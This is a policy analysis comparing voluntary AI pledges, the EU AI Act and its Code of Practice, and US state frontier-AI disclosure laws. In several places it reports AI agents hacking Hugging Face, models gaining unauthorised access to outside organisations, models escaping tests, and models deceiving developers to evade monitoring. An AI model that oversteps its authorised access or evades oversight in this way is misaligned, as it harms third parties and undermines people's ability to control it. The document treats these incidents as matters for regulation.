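Supporters see pledges as a trial run for law, in which companies try out a practice, governments learn what is feasible, and legislators then require it of everyone. OpenAI's June 2026 paper, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, lists the White House commitments among the "building blocks" of a safety framework that the United States already has. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. The EU code and some American state laws already contain versions of the Seoul promises on risk thresholds and published frameworks.

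Critics think that pledges mainly reduce the pressure to legislate, because legislatures have limited time and a signing ceremony makes a problem look dealt with. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The 2023 commitments were supposed to last until regulation replaced them, yet three years later the federal government was collecting signatures on another pledge.

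The events of 2026 give the critics some support. In May the White House put off an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded officials to call it off. In June Trump signed an order with a voluntary framework, under which developers may give the government early access to their models. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said that such frameworks "are not enough" and that the government must be able to block dangerous releases, according to CGTN (2026). Four months after the May order stalled, Zuckerberg drafted the accord and Musk signed it. One would expect this sequence if some executives preferred pledges to rules, but it doesn't prove that they offered the accord to prevent a law. The industry was also divided, since OpenAI had supported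 the May order.

The signatories and their allies also disagree about what the accord is for. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted as treating the job as done. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a report on AI risk at its first official meeting in October. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at that meeting. It has 120 days from then, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

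Both sides are partly right, because they are addressing different questions. Pledges have clearly influenced what later laws contain, but there is little evidence that they bring laws about sooner, and in Washington in 2026 they look more like a substitute for legislation. This record can't settle the dispute, because nobody knows whether Congress would have acted if the companies had promised nothing.

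A government can also enforce a pledge without passing a law, by pressuring companies that refuse to cooperate. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, argues that this has already happened with the government's testing of new models. It says that the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic was an implicit threat to other developers, and that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when refusal brings punishment. Such pressure might well make companies keep the accord's deadlines. But they would have to guess what officials want, which may change with the next administration, whereas under a statute they could read what they must do and challenge a penalty in court.

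## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models and lets a public authority fine those that break them. It applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the Future of Life Institute, which publishes a guide to the Act, this includes a developer that builds its model into its own product and sells it in the EU. A developer that sells its model only outside the EU may also have duties if a customer builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU. The institute thinks the Act's preamble supports this reading, but nobody has tested it yet.

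The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Duties on every developer

Article 53 gives every developer of a general-purpose model four main duties:

- Write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model, keep it up to date, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.
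- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of having their work mined for data.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train the model.

Only the training summary has to be public. National authorities that need the technical documentation can ask the AI Office to request it for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

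Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. This distinction makes sense because anyone can test a model whose weights are public but can learn little from the weights about which books or websites the developer used.

Article 53 does not require a model to perform well. A developer could state in its documentation that its model often invents drug names and still sell it to makers of medical software. The makers would know about the problem and, under the law, they would decide whether the model suits their product.

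### Further duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it.

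The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks, including cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, large-scale manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents involving biological or nuclear materials. The Act does not specify a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model or how many tests are enough. Much of that detail is in the Code of Practice.

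### The three chapters of the code

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model, covering details such as its size, the origin of its training data and the energy used to train it. The form marks which entries are for the AI Office and which are for companies that build on the model. Under the copyright chapter, signatories promise that the programs they use to collect web pages will not bypass paywalls and will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website can tell such programs to stay away. They also promise to take steps against outputs that infringe copyright and to give rights holders a way to complain.

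The safety and security chapter has ten commitments, which fit together as a process much like the one in company safety frameworks:

1. The developer writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office.
2. It identifies the systemic risks its model might pose. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
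3. It analyses each risk, using evaluations of the model and other evidence.
4. It compares the results with risk levels it has defined in advance, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable.
5. It adds safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour, and security measures against theft of the weights.
6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time of release, with its test results and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable.
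7. After release it watches for problems, reports serious incidents and keeps records.

The developer also has to make specific people responsible for managing the risks and give them adequate resources.

The Model Report is probably the most important difference between the Code and a company's own framework, because a regulator receives the developer's reasoning and can later hold the developer to it. But the AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the developer can release the model without waiting for a response.

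Incident reporting is the most precise part of the chapter. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

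An inspector can check these deadlines by comparing two dates. It is much harder to check whether the developer chose the right level of acceptable risk.

### What signing gains a developer

Under Commission guidelines quoted by the Future of Life Institute, officials will focus on whether developers that sign the code follow it, and signatories will "benefit from increased trust". The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. However, signing does not create a legal presumption that the developer complies with the Act.

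Developers that do not sign the code still have to show compliance, and the guidelines suggest they do so with a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with those in the code and explains the differences. The guidelines also warn that these developers may receive more requests for information, since the AI Office will know less about how they work.

More than two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts of the rules harmed innovation and that the copyright chapter was an overreach. Meta declined to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list. A separate code on marking AI-generated content had over 180 signatories by August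 2026, but signing it does not help a developer show compliance with Articles 53 and 55.

Meta's complaint about uncertainty is a little odd, since a company that doesn't sign the code has to rely on the Act's vaguer wording. Meta's complaint about scope is more serious. If the code goes further than the Act, a company that refuses the extra measures may comply fully with the Act and still attract closer scrutiny.

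### From a request to a fine

Only the Commission can enforce these duties, through the AI Office, but others can prompt it to act. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can send a formal alert about a dangerous model if a majority of its members agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

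The procedure has four main steps:

1. **Request for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the developer has to provide and by when.
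2. **Evaluation of the model (Article 92).** The Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to check compliance when the developer's information was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The developer must provide access, which can extend to source code.
3. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
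4. **Fine (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a developer that broke its duties intentionally or negligently, answered a request inadequately, refused access to its model or ignored a corrective measure.

Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards block almost every request for help with a biological weapon, but a customer finds an easy way around them and complains. The AI Office asks for the test results and gets a two-page summary. It then appoints experts, who get past the safeguards in 30 out of 100 attempts. The Commission tells the developer to strengthen the safeguards and to stop offering the model in the EU until it has. If the developer refuses, the Commission has a further ground for fining it.

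These steps can come in a different order. The Commission can fine a developer for sending misleading answers before anyone evaluates its model. The procedure can also end early if the Commission accepts a developer's offer to reduce a systemic risk and makes that offer legally binding. Unlike the White House pledges, the offer then carries a penalty if the developer breaks it.

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, or three-quarters of its annual revenue. The Commission has to keep any fine proportionate, so it would be unlikely to fine a small company that much for a minor breach.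 The company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the office (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some reports give later dates because the news came out in stages. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv about the requests that week. On 1 September, the Commission publicly confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

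The Commission asked most of the companies about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it contacted companies that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. The Commission asked them how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

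The copyright requests are evidence of how well developers comply with a legal duty before anyone can enforce it. The duty to publish a training summary had applied to new models for a year, yet many developers had published only sketchy information or none. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. For the rest, the duty seems to have worked little better than a voluntary pledge while there was no penalty for ignoring it.

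Two incidents that became public in July made the safety questions more important. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. A recall is the harshest measure in the Act. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised it publicly in connection with specific incidents.

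In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of binding requests and said that several Chinese companies had also received them, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The security questions now included whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

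By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission had opened no formal case by 6 December. Bloomberg reported that it was preparing investigations of both companies and might open them in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had therefore used the first of its four powers but had not announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine against any developer.

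### Whether the Act covers models in testing

A case against OpenAI or Anthropic would have to establish that the Act covers models that escape from a test, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether it does. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no jurisdiction over them.

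The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if nothing a developer did before release could count as a breach. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

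Both sides can cite the Act's preamble. Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it also excludes models used only for research before release. Under another provision, the Act still applies to "testing in real world conditions". Hacking a real company has real-world effects, but the provision seems to be about deliberate trials, and these developers believed their tests were contained.

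The answer may also depend on which models were involved. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face and that one of them was Sol, the company's flagship. The exemption for work before release would be much harder to apply to a model that was already on sale in Europe at the time.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have trouble supervising some of the most dangerous work that developers do. An agent that is still in the laboratory can attack another company just as a released one can. The Commission could ask about these incidents when the developer releases the model, but that would be too late to prevent the harm.

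### Staff and access to models

The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's powers began, according to Stan. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Earlier that year, Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. These counts may overlap, so adding them could be misleading.

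Even if the 38 new staff were in addition to the 40 already working on safety, there would be only two or three people for each of the more than 30 companies. They have to read replies and Model Reports, look into incidents, deal with complaints and run evaluations. A serious evaluation of a single model for biological risk could occupy several specialists for weeks, and the developer might release another version before they finished. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while the Commission was still studying the company's replies.

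The 60 members of the Scientific Panel advise the AI Office, which has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. Independent experts can also carry out evaluations for the Office. This outside help adds expertise more than it frees up officials' time, because they still have to decide what to test, check the results and defend their decision in court.

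The legal power to demand access to models should save the office some effort, because before August access depended largely on developers' goodwill. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos. Anthropic had also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission said that once its powers began, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

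### The objection that the rules burden innovation

Critics say the Act makes developers spend money on lawyers and paperwork instead of on better models, and that this hurts smaller European companies most. The Commission has partly accepted the general point. Its proposal to amend the Act, published by the Council of the EU, lists slower innovation among the problems with applying the law and would extend simpler documentation to somewhat larger companies.

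Osborne Clarke (2026) identifies the resulting law as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule. An August summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the same four powers and the same maximum fine.

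Defenders reply that the heaviest duties fall on the few companies able to pay for very large training runs. For these companies, testing and documentation cost little compared with training. Most of the leading developers had safety frameworks and tested for dangerous capabilities before the Act required either. The code gives these companies a single process for meeting the law in all 27 member states.

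This reply is convincing for OpenAI or Google, but less so for a mid-sized European developer whose model only just crosses the compute threshold. That company has to consider the same four risks as OpenAI, with far fewer staff and less revenue. The code lets smaller companies use simpler methods, but they still need someone who can test a model for biological risk, and such specialists are scarce. A company that adapts someone else's model usually avoids these demands, because under the Commission's guidelines it generally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

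Some large developers, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are instead pushing for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. They could supply technical detail that the Act lacks. But they already decide which risks are acceptable under the code, and leading the standards work would give them more influence over how others judge those decisions.

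### The objection that the rules are too weak

Other critics think the Act leaves too much to the companies. In November 2026 three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. As Uuk summarises their argument, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU should develop the ability to check claims about training compute and evaluation results. They also called on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

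Virkkunen says the existing rules are adequate to deal with AI agents that escape human control, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The law as written gives her a good case. The Commission does not have to rely on a developer's test results, because Article 92 lets it test the model itself, and it can remove a dangerous model from the European market. Few regulators have comparable powers over frontier developers.

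The letter does not really contradict her on this. Its main demands are that the EU use its existing powers and hire people who can check companies' claims. The research exemption is a harder problem, because more staff cannot help if a court decides that the Act does not cover testing. The Commission could answer much of the criticism by evaluating a frontier model and comparing the results with the developer's own report. It can do this while the dispute over testing continues, as long as it chooses a model already on sale in Europe.

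## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that require much less than the AI Act. California's SB 53, the first to take effect, requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. No official has to approve a framework, but a developer breaks the law if it departs from its framework or misleads people about whether it is following it. New York took much the same approach, and Illinois followed with a related law in 2026.

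### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill on frontier models, and asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. SB 53 follows their report. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 is "much narrower than its predecessor" and relies mainly on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025).

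The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the first training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Because the threshold is based on revenue rather than funding, a start-up that has raised billions but sells almost nothing does not need a safety framework.

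The compute threshold may leave a bigger gap, because several duties in SB 53 apply to the model rather than the company. If the legal count matches Kaplan's, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold, and Anthropic did not have to publish transparency reports for them. It publishes such reports anyway, but a less willing developer could publish only what the law requires.

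A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

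SB 53 sets no threshold of its own and requires no particular safeguard. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it could arguably comply by explaining that it rarely uses any.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. Every report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must explain the removal as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

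Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using frontier models inside the company. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The confidential summaries give the state some information about the period before release, which some European lawyers believe the AI Act does not cover.

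Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Only four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
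- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

This list helps explain why officials said the hacking of Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. A hack that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage could qualify only as deception of the developer, and only if it showed that catastrophe had become more likely. The list also means that if a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody was hurt. Under the EU's code of practice, a signatory would have five days to report the same theft.

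SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable at the time.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that maximum is 0.005% of revenue, compared with 3% under the AI Act. The total could be higher if a court counted each day of non-compliance as a separate violation, but the statute does not specify how to count violations. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

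### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. The original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the penalties by 90%.

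| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Office in charge | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
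| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for it | The attorney general | The attorney general |

New York's shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of acting while an incident is still under way. Its new office may matter more in the long run because it sits within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and has experience examining reluctant companies.

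Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315 in May 2026 to make developers of the largest models more transparent and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market research organisation, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right place to start when a technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The institute is usually wary of regulation, so its support suggests that disclosure is about the least controversial duty a legislature can impose on developers.

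After OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face, the laws' sponsors, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on the leading developers to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. The agreement should be independently verified, according to a press release from Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. SB 53 has no clause that would slow a developer down, so the sponsors had to ask the companies to do it voluntarily.

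### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses an "evidence dilemma" to explain why a legislature would choose disclosure. A government that regulates AI early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims.

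Under SB 53, California's officials receive documents from developers but, unlike the European Commission, have no power to test a model themselves. If a developer reported that its safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests when the true figure was 70%, the attorney general would need a whistleblower, an outside researcher or a lawsuit to find out. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that it hears enough about serious incidents. Some contributors to their report have since moved to organisations it concerns, including the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

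They argue that decisions made early in implementation will shape how California manages these risks for years. One such decision is which companies the law should cover. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it and whether outsiders can verify that. A compute threshold lets companies know in advance whether they are covered, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for a listed company, but is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

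States also have to decide how much detail to expect in a framework. Because SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their own rules, it gives their lawyers a reason to make those rules vague. A company that had voluntarily published a precise framework may decide that its precision is now a legal risk. California could counteract this by requiring a minimum level of detail, though that would reduce flexibility.

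Officials also have to decide which incident reports need attention first. Both developers and members of the public can file reports, and most reports will probably be trivial or mistaken. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Readers may be able to see a trend, such as a rise in models deceiving their developers, but not which developers are involved.

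### A developer weakens its framework

Suppose a large developer's published framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 30% on a test of how well it helps novices with biological weapons. In May 2027 its new model scores 40%. The safeguards would delay the launch by two months, so on 1 June the company raises the cutoff to 50%, and on 10 June it releases the model without them.

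Raising the cutoff does not in itself breach California's SB 53, which allows a developer to change its framework and does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. This change is clearly material, so the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, by 1 July. The transparency report is due by the day of release and must summarise the risk assessment and its results. A reader could therefore learn on 10 June that the model had scored 40% while the framework on the company's website still had a cutoff of 30%.

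The statute requires the company to comply with its framework but doesn't specify whether, during those three weeks, that means the version its executives have adopted or the version the public can read. If the company announced on 10 June that the release complied with its framework, the attorney general could argue that it had misled everyone who knew only the published version. The company would reply that the statement was true and made in good faith. It could avoid this dispute by publishing the new framework before the release.

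If the company released the model before raising the cutoff on 15 June, it would have broken the framework in force on the day of release, and the state could seek up to $1 million. Separately, a false justification for the change could be a materially misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. For example, the company might write that new research had shown the test to exaggerate the danger, while internal emails showed that executives only wanted to keep the launch date. If it wrote honestly that it had relaxed the cutoff to avoid a delay, it would be embarrassed but would probably have complied with the law.

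In New York, the amended act works in a similar way and would be in force by then. According to Hochul's announcement of the act, the state can sue a company for failing to submit required reports or for making false statements, so its case would be strongest if the company hid the change or lied about it. The penalty would be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois built its law around the same kinds of disclosure, which suggests a similar answer. The company would have to be open about its framework but could largely choose what to put in it.

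Anthropic's policy changes in 2025 and 2026 show that this example is realistic. The company published them with its reasons, as SB 53 now requires every large developer to do. The law makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, and a company that expects bad publicity may decide not to weaken it at all. But a company willing to accept brief criticism can still weaken its framework.

### The dispute over federal preemption

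Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from legislating on a subject altogether. Lawyers call this preemption. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 that July to remove it from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In December, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to look for state AI laws that conflict with national policy, challenge them in court, and attach conditions to some federal funding for the states concerned. The order exempted some subjects, including child safety.

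An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law by itself. To get SB 53 struck down, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution, for instance because it burdens trade between states too heavily. In November 2026 California was still implementing SB 53, and its governor was recommending stronger rules. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has led a bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, to repeal the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*. His office lists five Senate co-sponsors, all Democrats.

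Members of both parties have sought a compromise in which Congress would limit state laws and replace them with federal duties. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would preempt state laws related to AI development for three years. The scope of that phrase is open to dispute. The Washington Examiner counted the Illinois bill among the state measures the draft would not override, but that bill covers how companies manage the largest models, which would seem to be related to AI development. In July Obernolte followed with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

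Senate negotiators went further in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A separate Senate measure was closer to the state laws, with disclosure requirements for certain AI companies that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in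 Senate*).

Schatz and Mark Warner of Virginia then tried to force a vote on their own bill, with the support of Andy Kim of New Jersey. All three are Democrats, and Republicans controlled the Senate. The bill would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the federal government before public release, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). Schatz told Grube that the companies pioneering the technology should not regulate themselves. The same criticism applies to SB 53, which lets developers write the rules that the state enforces.

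In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat published a draft on lawsuits against developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### One national rule or several state laws

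The Trump administration's main argument for a single national rule is that a patchwork of state laws slows companies down. Perhaps a better argument is that developers can't sensibly train a different model for each state, so a state with a very strict rule may in practice decide which models everyone in the country can use, including people who never voted for its legislators. The federal government also has expertise no state can match, since it employs the specialists who know most about nuclear weapons and foreign hackers. California accepts part of this reasoning within its own borders, as SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

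So far, the patchwork of state laws is small. California and New York differ mainly in their deadlines, offices and penalties. A developer that can report an incident in 15 days can usually do so in three days, and it can publish one framework for both states. The burden would grow if many more states passed laws, especially if they required different tests. But Newsom has promoted SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York largely followed it.

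Supporters of state action add that the states have passed laws while Congress has not. Ziosi and colleagues see California's law as an experiment that can give federal legislators evidence. If the reporting threshold proves too high or frameworks become too vague, Congress can avoid repeating the mistake. A three-year ban on such state laws would stop the experiment just as the first annual reports are due.

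Whether preemption would make people safer depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. The September draft would have replaced three disclosure laws with a duty of care and a power to block dangerous models, and many supporters of the state laws might reasonably accept that trade. Banning state laws and relying only on voluntary federal commitments would be much worse for safety. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders that month to ask for a federal minimum that states could exceed. This would protect the stronger state laws but would not give companies the single rule they want.

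Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's own if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chose this option would follow only the federal rule, but breaking it would still violate California law.

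## Government checks before a model is released

The state laws let officials punish a developer after it has broken a rule. A government can also act earlier, by requiring the developer to do something or wait for something before it releases a model. This makes most sense for irreversible harm. A developer can't recall the copies of a model's weights once it has published them, and a fine wouldn't undo an epidemic. The drawback is that harmless models have to wait too, and officials must decide before anyone has seen how people use the model.

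Control before release takes four main forms:

- **Licence:** the developer may not release the model until an authority gives permission.
- **Filing:** the developer sends documents to an authority. In the simplest version it can then go ahead, but some authorities accept a filing only once they are satisfied with it.
- **Mandatory test:** the model has to go through a prescribed test, and the law may or may not bar the release of one that fails.
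- **Requested delay:** officials ask the developer to wait. It has no legal duty to agree, but may worry about what happens if it refuses.

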